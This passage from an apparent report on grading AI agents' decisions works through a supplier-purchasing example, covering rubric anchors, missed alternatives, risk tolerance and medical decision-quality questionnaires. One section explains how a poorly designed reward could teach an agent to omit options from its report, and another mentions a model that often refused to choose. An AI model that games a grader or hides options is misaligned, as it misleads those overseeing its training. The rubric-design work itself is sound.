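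- **1:** Its figures favour the option it chose, but the comparison contains an error or omits a cost or possibility that the agent had found.
- **2:** The comparison is correct and complete on the agent's own evidence, and the agent stated what would reverse it.

The last requirement comes from one of Spetzler and colleagues' prompts for checking one's reasoning, which asks what it would take to switch to another alternative. An agent that cannot make the call would switch if the chance of lateness were below one in six. Giving this figure shows how close the decision is and which estimate it depends on.

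The words "its own" keep the reasoning criterion separate from the information criterion. Suppose the agent relied on a poor source that put A's chance of being late at 10%. A's expected cost would then be 46,000, and the agent would be right to choose A based on that figure. The mistake belongs under information. If the grader also marks down the reasoning, the agent loses points twice for one error, and the developer can't tell which skill it lacks. Similarly, a wrong deadline belongs under the frame. Which result is better depends on the principal's values, and here the firm cares only about average cost.

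Some reasoning can't be checked with arithmetic, such as when the agent has to decide whether A's late deliveries came from a strike that has ended or from a shortage of drivers that hasn't. To get the best score in Yang and colleagues' rubric for explaining a behaviour that keeps changing, a response must compare several plausible causes and argue from the evidence for the most likely one. Human scorers found this dimension, causal reasoning, the hardest to judge, because they could reasonably disagree about whether a response had compared explanations or only mentioned a plausible one. That is a reason to have the agent put figures on the form wherever it can.

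Graders can also confuse good reasoning with a conclusion they like. Ozturk Birim and colleagues include an agreement criterion in their rubric, for which the grader takes the role of an experienced executive and rates how far it agrees with the recommendation. They compared a language model's scores with the average scores of 16 managers on ten cases. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the cases in the same order, was 0.92 for the quality of the justification and 0.90 for keeping to constraints, but 0.70 for agreement. The sample was small, and the managers' scores were an unreliable standard because the average correlation between any two managers was 0.16. Still, the results favour asking a grader to assess the argument rather than whether it would have made the same choice.

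### What a program can check

The program that checks the form against the log already repeats the arithmetic and compares the order with the agent's stated choice, which covers most of the reasoning criterion. It can also find the probability at which the choice would change. For the frame criterion, it can compare the deadline, quantity and supplier on the order with those in the instruction. For the information criterion, it can confirm that the agent wrote its plan before making the call.

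The grader has to decide whether the instruction leaves out something important, whether the dispatcher could have known it, and whether last year's deliveries are a good guide to this week's. It should do this before anyone relies on the program's arithmetic, because a calculation based on the agent's own estimates can make a failure to investigate look justified. If the agent assumes A will never be late, the calculated value of the call is zero. At a 5% chance of lateness the call is worth up to 2,500, and its value peaks at about 8,333 when the chance is one in six and the two suppliers are equally good choices. An agent that is overconfident about A could therefore justify skipping the call, and the grader can detect this only by judging where the agent's probability came from.

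An incident-response metric shows what can happen when a program takes over the judgment as well. Drammeh (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response*, scores the advice that language models give during a software outage. Drammeh calls the score Decision Quality and computes it as

0.4 × validity + 0.3 × specificity + 0.3 × correctness.

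Validity is the share of proposed actions that are technically feasible. For specificity, a program searches for details such as version numbers and exact commands, and gives no credit for "check logs" or "investigate". For correctness, the program counts how many words of the known solution appear in the advice. A version of this scoring for purchasing would mark down "find out whether A will be late", the most valuable step in the supplier problem, and would reward the precision of an order even if it went to the wrong supplier.

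Drammeh acknowledges that matching words cannot detect advice that is wrong for the circumstances, and that no human experts had checked the scores. All 348 trials used the same outage. Every response from the two systems that used a language model got full marks for validity, so 40% of the score did not distinguish between them. One of the systems, which split the task into three prompts, scored 0.692 in all 116 trials, although its settings allowed the wording to vary. Drammeh presents this consistency as a strength, but the score would be useless as a training reward, since an agent cannot learn which of its attempts was better if they all score the same.

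### Three published rubrics compared

Drammeh's metric has little in common with decision quality in the older sense beyond the name. The comparison with the other two rubrics is easiest to see element by element:

| Element | Spetzler and colleagues (checklist for people) | Yang and colleagues (conflicting notes) | Drammeh (software outages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Purpose, scope and point of view | In part: noticing that the request leaves the answer open | Omitted |
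| Alternatives | Range and quality of the options | Omitted | In part: feasibility of the proposed actions |
| Information | Facts and probabilities worth having | Questions asked; faithfulness to the stored notes | Omitted |
| Values | Wants and trade-offs | Omitted, though many notes concern preferences | Omitted |
| Reasoning | Explanation of the choice | Causes of the conflict; confidence matched to evidence | Omitted |
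| Commitment to action | Readiness to follow through | Omitted | In part: advice specific enough to carry out |

The checklist omits nothing, but its anchors need rewriting before a model can apply them to an agent. Its lists of traps are a good source of criteria because many describe behaviour that would show up in a record, such as plunging in without considering the frame, assuming the future will be just like the past, and letting money already spent affect the choice.

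Yang and colleagues' rubric has the most usable anchors of the three. Its coverage has gaps because it was designed to test how an assistant handles conflicting notes, so it would be a poor rubric for purchasing on its own. An agent could get full marks for resolving a conflict between two reports on A's punctuality without requesting a quotation from anyone else. For 62 high-risk cases, mainly about medical care and authorisation, the grader also records whether the assistant recommended a consequential action before checking the disputed facts. Yang and colleagues keep this result out of the total, so good marks elsewhere cannot offset it.

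Drammeh's metric doesn't measure information or reasoning, so an agent that guessed the right fix would score as well as one that diagnosed the fault. The correctness score also requires a known solution, so it can be used for a staged outage but not for a real purchase.

Neither of the two rubrics for language models scores the search for alternatives. Part of the reason may be practical, since a grader can check a figure or source in the record, but the record doesn't include options the agent never thought of.

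## Grading alternatives the agent did not consider

Suppose the purchasing agent could also split its order and buy 500 parts from each supplier. At half of each quotation, the parts would cost 20,000 + 25,000 = 45,000. If A's half came late, B's half would keep the line running for most of the delay, so lateness would cost 10,000 instead of 60,000. The expected cost is

45,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 47,000.

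An agent that never thinks of splitting, and has no way to call A, will compare 52,000 with 50,000 and order from B. It can keep to the deadline, take A's record from the right file, do the sum correctly and earn full marks for frame, information and reasoning. It still loses 3,000, which is more than the 2,000 it would have lost by choosing A over B.

This makes alternatives the hardest element to grade, because a form that omits an option can still look complete.

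The omission also distorts other parts of the record. If p is A's chance of being late, the three options cost

A: 40,000 + 60,000p

Split: 45,000 + 10,000p

B: 50,000

A is cheapest when p is below 10%, the split is cheapest between 10% and 50%, and B is cheapest above 50%. An agent that knows only A and B will write that it would switch to A below one in six, which is correct only if the order can't be split. It will also overvalue the call to A. Knowing whether A will be late lowers the expected cost to 42,000 before the price of the call. That saves 8,000 compared with B but only 5,000 compared with the split. If the call costs 6,000, the agent would make it and spend 48,000 on average, when it could have split the order for 47,000.

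At the original price of 500, however, an agent that makes the call loses nothing by overlooking the split, because A alone is cheaper if A will be on time and B alone is cheaper if A will be late. How much a missed option matters therefore depends on what else the agent did, and a grader that marks down every omission will sometimes penalise an agent that handled the decision perfectly.

### How much people miss

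A grader reading a form that lists only two suppliers has to notice that the list is too short. Psychologists have studied this problem with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used the example of a car that won't start. They showed one group of mechanics a tree with seven branches, including battery charge, the ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems", and asked how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Another group saw the same tree without three of its main branches. This group should have counted all the failures from the missing branches under "all other problems", but the mechanics counted too few there, and so did students.

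In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the domain were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for branches missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: the missing causes don't come to mind, the boundaries between branches are unclear, or readers trust whoever drew the tree. A warning might help a grader that relies too readily on a tidy form, but a grader that fails to come up with the missing option needs another source of options.

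People also miss many good options when they have to produce the options themselves. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes experiments in which students at the University of Oklahoma had unlimited time to suggest ways to relieve the campus parking shortage. Other participants judged which suggestions were feasible, and another group rated how good they were. A typical student produced 11.2 ideas, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The pooled list from all the students contained 25 ideas that good. Almost two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time, but only 7% suggested the highest-rated idea, improving the local trolley and bus services.

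In a follow-up, neither of two paid groups did significantly better than an unpaid group. One could earn up to a dollar per idea, depending on its quality, and the other earned 50 cents per idea regardless of quality. The students also didn't know how much they had missed. When they finished, their median estimate of how many good ideas remained was about three. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published this line of research in a journal, in *An evaluation of human act generation performance*.

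Some people came close to the standard set by the pooled list. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked undergraduates and psychology graduate students for ways to house a penniless Canadian friend who could not legally work. On average, the graduate students found 5.0 of the six general types of solution, and the undergraduates found 3.2. The graduate students had no special expertise in this problem, but they scored nearly twice as high as the undergraduates on a test that asks for unusual uses of household objects. A firm choosing people to write a reference list of purchasing options might therefore benefit from looking for this ability as well as purchasing experience.

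These results are about people, and a language model that can write fifty suggestions in a few seconds may fail differently. To measure how well a grader notices omissions, a developer can start with a record in which the agent compared all three options and split the order. In one copy, the developer deletes the split and changes the order to B. In a second copy, the split stays on the form, but an arithmetic error makes B look cheapest. Both copies end in the same loss of 3,000, so if the grader catches the flaw in the second copy more often, it is worse at finding omissions than errors. The test also needs unaltered records, because otherwise a grader that flagged every form would get a perfect score.

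### Finding the missing options

The simplest way to help the grader is to have it list options from the agent's instructions before it opens the record. The order matters because an existing list steers people's search. In one of Gettys' experiments, participants guessed what an unknown place might be from clues such as unusual smells and short visits. Those who first saw the suggestion "bakery" tended to think of restaurants and flower shops, while those who saw "dump" tended to think of chemical plants and sewage works. Asking for a guess that fitted the clues for a different reason almost eliminated the bias in people who managed to produce one. A grader that has just read a comparison of suppliers A and B may similarly look for a supplier C and overlook using both.

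General prompts may help more than examples. In another experiment, Gettys' participants could turn a broad strategy into specific actions, but they were relatively poor at seeing the broad strategy behind a specific action and using it to think of other actions. For purchasing, the prompts could suggest changing the supplier, the quantity, the delivery date or the need for the parts. "Change the quantity" leads fairly directly to the split.

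The grader's list has two weaknesses. If the grader and the agent are the same model, or learned from much the same text, they may overlook the same options. Asking the same grader again may not help much, since people who returned to a problem after a week mostly produced variations on their earlier ideas. The grader can also suggest impossible options. For example, B might refuse orders below 1,000 parts, and the grader cannot check with B. About 20% of the ideas in the first parking study were impractical or fanciful.

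A reference list prepared in advance avoids some of this. Experts can check that each option is feasible and estimate its cost, so the grader only has to check whether the agent considered it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such yes-or-no criteria atomic. "Did the agent consider buying from both suppliers?" is much easier to answer than "did the agent miss anything?" But experts are expensive, each new task needs a new list, and experts can miss options too. They should write their lists separately before comparing them. In Gettys' parking experiments, two people working together did not do significantly better than one person alone, but the combined lists of two people who had worked separately did better than either.

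For a task with a precise mathematical description, a solver can replace the experts, but its list of alternatives is complete only for the options that the description's variables can represent. If the variables are the quantities to buy from suppliers A and B, the solver will find the split even if nobody thought of it, but it cannot do so if the only variable is which supplier to use. Neither description lets it find the option of borrowing parts from another factory, because no variable represents that option.

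### Pooling other attempts

Reinforcement learning makes options easier to collect, because the agent already attempts each task many times. The developer can gather every option that appears in a batch of rollouts, merge minor variations, remove infeasible options and estimate the cost of the rest. Gettys built the reference list for the parking problem in much the same way. Chen and colleagues describe related rubrics, with criteria written to bring out the differences between candidate responses. Using pooled options to grade an agent's purchasing decisions is a proposal that combines these two approaches.

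Pooling works well for options that the agent finds occasionally. If each rollout has a 7% chance of mentioning the split, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%.

At 3% per rollout it falls to 39%, and if the agent never thinks of splitting, more rollouts won't help. Training can make this worse, because the agent's rollouts may mention fewer alternatives as it settles on ordering from B. The reference list would then shrink just when the agent most needs correcting. The developer can counter this by keeping options from earlier batches and adding some from other models.

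The rollouts should not see each other's lists while searching. Gettys tested sharing by linking pairs of people by computer, so that each saw the other's ideas but believed a program had produced them. The linked pairs generated 41% more ideas than pairs working apart, but most of the extra ideas were small variations, and the quality-weighted score was only 6.9% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

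The list of options used to grade a rollout must also exclude that rollout's own ideas. Suppose the grader compares the agent's choice with the best option in the pool, and only one rollout mentions the split. That rollout underestimates the split's advantages and orders from B. If the pool includes the split, the rollout scores lower than it would have without mentioning it, and the agent may learn to leave options off the form. Grading each rollout against the options found by the others removes this incentive.

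Meng and colleagues proved a similar point for their replay method, in which an agent returns to a saved point and tries a different action. They choose the alternative using only what came before the decision, so the choice doesn't depend on the agent's action. If it did, a bad action could look good because it happened to be compared with a weak alternative, and training could move the agent in the wrong direction.

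### Trying an option in a simulator

A simulator can show what the missing option would have been worth by replaying the decision with the split in place of the order to B. The split costs 45,000 or 55,000, with a standard deviation of 4,000, so its advantage of 3,000 over B reaches two standard errors after about eight simulated orders. Telling A from B took 576 orders because A's costs vary more and the difference between A and B is smaller.

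Eight runs for every option at every decision would still be expensive in a long task. Meng and colleagues reduce the cost by training a predictor to estimate what each action contributed, then replaying only a random selection to correct its errors. Their estimate is

credit = d + (S/q)(D − d),

where d is the prediction, D is the difference that the replay finds, q is the probability of choosing that action for replay, and S is 1 if the replay takes place and 0 if it doesn't. The division by q makes the corrections balance out on average. In an artificial environment where the researchers could calculate the true values, the typical error fell from 0.116 with the predictor alone to 0.067 with replays.

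Individual estimates can still be far off. Suppose an action has a predicted credit of 0.2 and had a 5% chance of being selected, and the replay shows a difference of 1. The estimate becomes 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 16.2, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Such errors cancel over many decisions, but they make the method a poor way to tell whether the agent overlooked something important in a particular purchase.

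The method can also test only the alternatives that the agent's tools allow. Meng and colleagues tested it on agents that answer questions by searching, reading, verifying and giving a final answer, and the alternatives came from those actions. In a purchasing simulator that offered only "order from A" and "order from B", the method could not test splitting the order. A separate quantity field for each supplier would make the split possible, but the simulator can put a value on an unexpected option only if its model of the firm is detailed enough to include the consequences, such as what happens to the production line when half the parts arrive.

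### Which omissions should count

With a good reference list, a grader could find something missing from almost any decision. Gettys measured how many of the valuable actions people found, rather than expecting them to list every possible action, because the possibilities are virtually infinite. His main score added up the ratings of a person's ideas. That makes some sense for a university, which can build a car park and also run more buses, but the firm will place only one order. An extra option helps the firm only if it is better than the best one already on the form. Ten more suppliers at 55,000 each would add nothing, and once the agent has found the split, a slightly different division of the order might add very little.

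Even a valuable option may not be worth looking for. An omission should count against the agent when

chance of finding the option × expected saving > cost of looking.

If asking B about a half order costs 200 in staff time and B is equally likely to agree or refuse, the expected saving is 0.5 × 3,000 = 1,500, so the agent should ask. If trying to find and approve a new supplier by Friday would cost 2,000 and have a 10% chance of saving 5,000, the expected saving is 500, so the agent is right not to try.

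In the second case, the grader should use the 10% chance of finding a new supplier that applied before anyone looked, even if the reference list names one that would have saved 5,000. This is easy to get wrong, because the named supplier makes it look as if the agent wasted the money. To help estimate the chance, the developer can count how many of the pooled rollouts that searched for a new supplier found one.

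These considerations suggest the following anchors for the alternatives criterion:

- **0:** The agent considered only the options it was given, although looking for others was worth the cost.
- **1:** It looked for others but missed a better option that was worth finding, or it found one and dismissed it without estimating its cost.
- **2:** It compared the best option worth finding with the others, or no further search was worth the cost.

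The last part of the top anchor protects the agent that called A for 500 and did not need the split. The anchors give no credit for the number of options, since an agent could otherwise fill every form with suppliers it did not intend to use. An option counts as considered only if its cost is on the form and, where that cost depends on a supplier's agreement, there is an enquiry in the log.

A developer who controls a simulation can decide in advance whether B accepts half orders. In a live purchase, the grader often won't have that information. It could ask a human buyer to check, but it should not deduct marks for a missed option until someone confirms that the option was available. Some real omissions will then go unpenalised, so scores for alternatives will tend to be too high on live purchases and more reliable in simulation.

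## Writing the principal's values and attitude to risk into the rubric

Even when the list of options is complete, the best one depends on what the principal wants. Suppose A's chance of being late falls to 15%, B refuses half orders, and the agent cannot call A. A's expected cost is then 49,000, against 50,000 for B. A large manufacturer that could cover a delay with a week's profit should order from A. A small firm that would miss its payroll after losing 60,000 may be right to pay the extra 1,000 for certainty. Yet both firms could give the agent the same instruction and receive the same form from it.

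If the rubric doesn't specify which firm the agent is buying for, the grader will base its scores on whatever attitude it acquired in training, and the agent will learn the grader's values instead of the principal's. To prevent this, a developer has to list the principal's objectives, set the trade-offs between them, separate strict limits from preferences, and find out the principal's attitude to risk.

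### Listing the objectives

A principal who is asked to list what they want will probably leave out much of it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down their objectives in choosing a business school, then showed them 28 possible objectives and asked which were relevant to them. The 62 students with usable answers ticked 13.6 on average, but 7.6 of these were missing from their own lists. Of these students, 71% had left out at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest.

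More time did not solve the problem. In another of the studies, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think and still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had thought of themselves. Such high ratings suggest that they were not ticking items just to look thorough. A bogus objective that the researchers slipped into the ratings averaged only 2.9.

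Keeney found the same pattern at Seagate Software, where he interviewed 12 executives about the company's objectives and prompted them to consider customers, shareholders and other groups. The average executive named 14 of the 39 specific objectives on their combined list. Bond and colleagues did not test whether such omissions lead to worse decisions. But a grader that has only the purchasing manager's list will not deduct marks when an agent ignores objectives the manager forgot.

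A developer can therefore collect lists of objectives from several people, such as the production and finance managers, and have the principal confirm the combined version. A follow-up paper, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), found that people listed more objectives when they saw category names, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Seeing sample objectives helped less.

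Some items on the list should not count separately. Bond and colleagues distinguish fundamental objectives, which the decision-maker wants for their own sake, from means objectives, which help achieve something else. Punctual delivery is a means objective for the manufacturer, because it matters only for avoiding the 60,000 that an idle line costs. A rubric that rewarded punctuality and also counted the cost of a delay would penalize the delay twice and push the agent towards B.

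### Trade-offs and limits

Suppose the firm also wants to reduce emissions. A flies the parts in, emitting 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while B sends them by rail, emitting 1 tonne. Asking the manager whether cost or emissions matters more will not help much, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake.

Decision analysts deal with this by swing weighting. The manager imagines an offer that is worst on both counts, with a price of 50,000 and emissions of 5 tonnes, and decides which improvement would be worth more: cutting the price to 40,000 or cutting the emissions to 1 tonne. The more valuable swing gets 100 points. If that is the price, and the manager gives the emissions swing 20 points, then saving 4 tonnes is worth a fifth of 10,000, or 500 a tonne. Adding this to the expected costs gives

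A: 49,000 + 5 × 500 = 51,500

B: 50,000 + 1 × 500 = 50,500

so B is now better even for a firm that does not mind risk.

The rubric should state the price per tonne and leave out the points, because the points are correct only when the quotations differ by 10,000. If next week's quotations differed by 1,000, a grader using the same points would value a tonne at only 50.

The manager should put prices only on things the firm would give up for money. If no discount would persuade the firm to use an unapproved supplier, the approved list is a limit, and an agent that treats it as a preference will sooner or later buy from an unapproved supplier that offers a large enough discount. Delivery by Friday is a preference if the firm would accept Saturday for a saving of 20,000, and an agent that treats it as a limit will reject offers the firm would have taken.

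It may help to state in the rubric what happens when a limit is crossed. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between safe and risky options, then reworded the questions. When the bad outcome had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording shifted the point at which models switched between options by 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalised scale. When no consequence was stated, the shift was 0.15 to 0.24. The comparison used only three cases of each kind, and the models were choosing rather than grading.

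### Certainty equivalents and risk tolerance

If a firm cares only about cost, the only other value to settle is its attitude to risk. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain cost is the sure cost that the firm would find equally bad. A's certainty equivalent is its expected cost of 49,000 if the firm is indifferent to risk, and higher if the firm is cautious.

Analysts can summarise the firm's attitude to risk in one number, its risk tolerance, R, instead of asking about every purchase. To estimate R roughly, they ask the firm to imagine a coin toss that either wins some amount or loses half of it, and to name the largest amount at which it would accept. A firm that would risk losing 25,000 to win 50,000, but would go no higher, has an R of about 50,000.

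The usual formula assumes exponential utility, under which each further unit of cost hurts more than the one before. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain cost is then

R ln E[exp(cost/R)],

where E stands for the expected value. The exponential gives extra weight to large costs, and the logarithm converts the result back into money. For a firm with R = 500,000, ordering from A is equivalent to a sure cost of

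500,000 × ln(0.85 × e^0.08 + 0.15 × e^0.2) ≈ 49,500,

and for a firm with R = 50,000, it is equivalent to

50,000 × ln(0.85 × e^0.8 + 0.15 × e^2) ≈ 54,900.

B costs 50,000 for certain, so the first firm should order from A and the second from B. The choice changes at an R of about 243,000, so the agent only needs to determine whether the firm's R is above or below that figure.

R should reflect how much the firm can afford to lose as well as how the manager feels about risk. *One Size Fits None* (2026), which examines investment advice from language models, notes that financial standards require advisers to assess a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. The models focused almost entirely on willingness. The exponential formula has a related weakness, because it treats a loss of 60,000 the same way whether the firm is rich or about to default on a loan. If a particular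 loss would bankrupt the firm, a limit on the chance of that loss is clearer than a very low R.

### Many small decisions

An agent that learns "this firm is cautious, so choose B" will choose the wrong supplier on smaller orders. Suppose an order is a tenth of the size, so A costs 4,000 if it is on time and 10,000 if it is late, and B costs 5,000. Even with R = 50,000, A's certainty equivalent is only about 4,950, so the cautious firm should order from A. Choosing B costs an extra 100 per order on average, or 50,000 over 500 orders.

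Asking the wrong person can cause the same loss. A purchasing manager who is blamed for every late delivery might give an R of 50,000 when the company's own R is 500,000. On 50 full-size orders a year, the manager's caution would cost the company 50,000 on average.

However, repeating a bad gamble does not make it a good one. Under exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent orders add up, so a firm that should refuse A for one order should also refuse it for fifty identical ones. Small orders must also be independent to be treated as small gambles. If one strike at A would delay ten of them together, they amount to the full-size gamble, and the cautious firm should buy from B. To check for this, the grader needs to see the firm's other open orders with A.

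### A criterion the grader can apply

The grader does not need to calculate logarithms. The program that checks the agent's arithmetic can compute the certainty equivalents, and the rubric can describe the attitude in words: "This firm will pay up to about 5,900 above the average cost to avoid a 15% chance of losing 60,000." For the firm with the higher risk tolerance, the figure is about 500. The criterion could then be "the agent chose according to the principal's objectives, trade-offs, limits and attitude to risk":

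- **0:** The agent broke a firm limit, or replaced a value the principal had stated with one of its own in a way that could affect the choice.
- **1:** It kept to the limits and used the stated values, but it overlooked an objective that could affect the choice or filled a gap in the values without saying so.
- **2:** It applied every stated value that could affect the choice. Where a gap could affect the choice, it asked the principal or, if a question was not worth the cost, stated its assumption.

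The agent loses marks here for using the wrong R, and under the reasoning criterion for a mistake in the calculation. The grader should not mark A down for being risky or B for being expensive, because the certainty equivalents already account for both.

### Whether a grader would follow it

Nobody appears to have tested whether a grader applies a stated attitude to risk or reverts to its own. The closest evidence comes from models making choices, and it shows that they have attitudes of their own. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini were more risk-averse than the people they were simulating.

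Several newer models are closer to neutral, but they differ. Mikaelson and colleagues offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a coin toss worth ten on average. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the toss at 9.5 tokens, which counts as neutral on the study's scale, whether it was choosing for itself or for a person. Claude Opus 5 valued it at 8.0 and Kimi K3 at 7.8 when choosing for a person. If these attitudes carry over to grading, a GPT-5.6 Sol grader might mark down a cautious firm's order from B, and a Kimi K3 grader might mark down a tolerant firm's order from A. A developer who upgrades the grader would also have to retest it, because versions of a model can differ. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was even more cautious than Opus 5 and often refused to choose.

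The frontier models were also more cautious when the stakes were higher. Opus 5 valued gambles averaging $10 at about 5% below their expected value, and gambles averaging $10 million at about 15% below. Under the exponential formula, this implies a risk tolerance of about $25 for the small gambles and about $8 million for the large ones. No company has a risk tolerance of $25, so an agent or grader that valued gambles this way would be far too cautious on small orders.

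*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people in drone navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. The study measured how dangerous each situation seemed to a model separately from what the model then did. Five of the six models ranked in almost the same order, from most to least cautious, in all three tasks. Together, the models covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people, so a model grader might be least reliable for unusually cautious or bold principals.

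Instructions can change these attitudes, but not precisely. In Wang, Li and Chen's *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), telling one small model to be aggressive raised its score on a standard test of financial risk tolerance from 23 to 45, and telling it to be cautious lowered the score to 16. Giving models up to 40 sample choices that followed a particular utility function did not help them predict other choices that followed it. Fine-tuning on such choices worked much better. For one exponential function, a fine-tuned Llama model matched 92% of new choices. The choices were partly random, so even someone who knew the function could have predicted only 99% of them. All the models were small by current standards, and larger ones may follow a written R more closely.

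A model can also respond to an instruction about risk when it should not. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gave models an attitude to risk by telling them how much they would pay for a coin toss, then had them bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best bid is whatever the item is worth to the bidder, regardless of attitude to risk, yet the risk-averse instruction made models bid too low. A grader that reads "this firm is cautious" might similarly favour B on the small orders, where even the cautious firm should choose A. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), a risk-averse instruction hardly changed the minimum prices that models set in other auctions, apparently because they were already conservative.

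These are reasons to let the program calculate the certainty equivalents, so that the grader never has to interpret a word like "cautious". A developer can check for remaining drift by having the grader score an order from A twice, once for a firm with R = 500,000 and once for a firm with R = 50,000. The mark should be lower for the second firm.

### Rubrics for individual users

Several groups have written separate rubrics for individual users, though mainly to capture personal tastes. In *PREFINE* (2025), a model played a user and wrote three to five criteria for judging stories. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) derives yes-or-no criteria from a user's history and scores a response by the share of them it meets.

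Helzner's simulations suggest that past choices are a doubtful guide to a firm's values. If a firm placed all its past orders with supplier B, the criterion derived from those orders might be "prefers B", even though the firm chose B only because supplier A used to be late 20% of the time.

The firm can instead write down its values and try them out. In *iRULER* (2026), participants wrote their own criteria for feedback on writing, applied them to samples and found flaws in their rubrics as they went. A purchasing manager could test a draft rubric on a few old orders. If it gave full marks to an order the manager would have rejected, it probably left out an objective or put the wrong price on one.

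Only part of the rubric needs to change from firm to firm. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) tested personal criteria for what an assistant should remember about 20 simulated users. The personal criteria helped most for users with stable preferences, possibly because the general criteria already covered the errors common with users whose preferences changed. In purchasing, all firms could use the same criteria for frame, information and reasoning, but each would have its own objectives, prices, limits and R. A comparable measure in medicine checks whether patients receive treatments that match their goals.

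### When the agent should ask

Often the principal will not have stated an R. Ordering from A for the cautious firm would leave it about 4,900 worse off, while ordering from B for the tolerant firm would leave it only about 500 worse off. An agent that cannot ask should therefore choose B unless it is about 90% sure that the firm is tolerant. If both kinds of firm are equally likely, asking would save about 260 on average, which may not justify interrupting a manager over one order. But the answer would also apply to later orders, so asking once at the start is more worthwhile.

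"How do you feel about risk?" is too vague to be useful. The agent could instead ask, "Would you rather pay 50,000 for certain, or 40,000 with a 15% chance that it becomes 100,000?" The person may still answer differently another time. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used people's repeated answers about their risk tolerance to measure how much models' financial advice changed when the answers did. In a scripted test, when the client corrected an answer after a clarifying question, nearly all the change it had caused in the advice disappeared. The advice still responded when the client confirmed the new answer. An agent that gets an unexpected value of R should therefore check it with the person before acting.

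Some principals will not want to answer. Ozturk Birim and colleagues note that management researchers consider vague objectives sometimes useful because they preserve flexibility and consensus. The agent can then use another response from Yang and colleagues' policy for unresolved conflicts, such as deferring the decision or giving conditional advice. For example, it could recommend A if the firm can absorb a loss of 60,000, and B otherwise.

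### Harm to people outside the firm

A firm's risk tolerance applies to its own losses and does not entitle it to risk other people's safety. Suppose A's parts are cheap because one batch in a hundred has a flaw that could injure whoever uses the product. If the rubric lets the firm choose the penalty for injuries, a firm that sets it at zero will train its agent to ignore them. The developer can prevent this by including a strict rule against serious harm to others, which the principal cannot remove.

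Minor harms need different treatment. Almost every purchase harms someone slightly, for example through the noise of a delivery lorry, so a limit on all minor harms would forbid almost every purchase. Subtracting a penalty from the score for each harm is more practical, but the firm has a reason to set the penalty too low, so the developer or a regulator would have to set it.

It can also be unclear whose attitude to risk should count. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, the model manages a pension fund for teachers. Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed return of 6% a year to an even chance of 12% or 2%, although the gamble averaged 7%, and it objected that the teachers had not consented to the risk. The scenario did not describe the fund's or the teachers' attitude to risk, so the model supplied one. A grader with the same instructions would also have to supply one, and could justify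 either a high or a low mark.

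## How medicine built and tested measures of decision quality

Doctors also have to advise on choices where the right answer depends on what the patient wants. A woman with early breast cancer can usually choose between a mastectomy, which removes the breast, and a lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour. Women live equally long after either, but a lumpectomy usually requires radiation, and the two operations differ in how the chest looks afterwards and in the risk that the cancer returns in the same breast. Neither a hospital's mastectomy rate nor its patients' survival can therefore show whether those patients are choosing well.

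Karen Sepucha, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, and her colleagues have built questionnaires called Decision Quality Instruments to measure decision quality. They are probably the most developed attempt to score real decisions without using the outcomes. An international group of clinicians, patients and researchers had agreed that in a good decision, the patient is informed and receives treatment that matches their goals. The instruments score each part of this definition separately. The knowledge score is the percentage of factual questions that a patient answers correctly, and the concordance score is the percentage of patients in a group whose treatment matched their goals.

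The knowledge score covers one of the six elements, information, and the concordance score covers two more, values and whatever reasoning led from them to the choice. The questionnaire's writers fix the frame and the alternatives when they decide which treatments to ask about, so a patient who overlooked a third treatment would not score lower.

### Building a questionnaire

Each instrument covers a single decision. In *Measuring decision quality*, Lee, Wetschler and colleagues (2014) describe building one for the decision whether to have chemotherapy after surgery for early breast cancer. They used the clinical literature and patient focus groups to list facts a patient should know and goals she might have. Then 17 patients and 27 clinicians rated the list for accuracy, importance and completeness. Survey experts turned the results into questions and interviewed six patients to check that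 they understood the questions. Finally, the team tested the questionnaire by post on 352 patients, and 89 clinicians and 35 healthy volunteers answered the knowledge questions for comparison.

The field test helped the team remove bad questions. They flagged a knowledge question as too easy if more than 80% of the healthy volunteers got it right, and as too hard if fewer than half of the clinicians did. They dropped a question about whether chemotherapy can cause hair loss because it was too easy. They also dropped the goal of avoiding the cost of extra treatment, which only 5.4% of patients placed among their top three.

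Some goals mattered a great deal to patients but did little to distinguish between the treatments. About 80% of patients rated "live as long as possible" ten out of ten, and the average rating was nearly the same among patients who had chemotherapy (9.87) as among those who did not (9.64). A purchasing rubric would have the same problem with a goal like "keep the factory running", which every firm shares and does not by itself favour either supplier.

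### What patients knew

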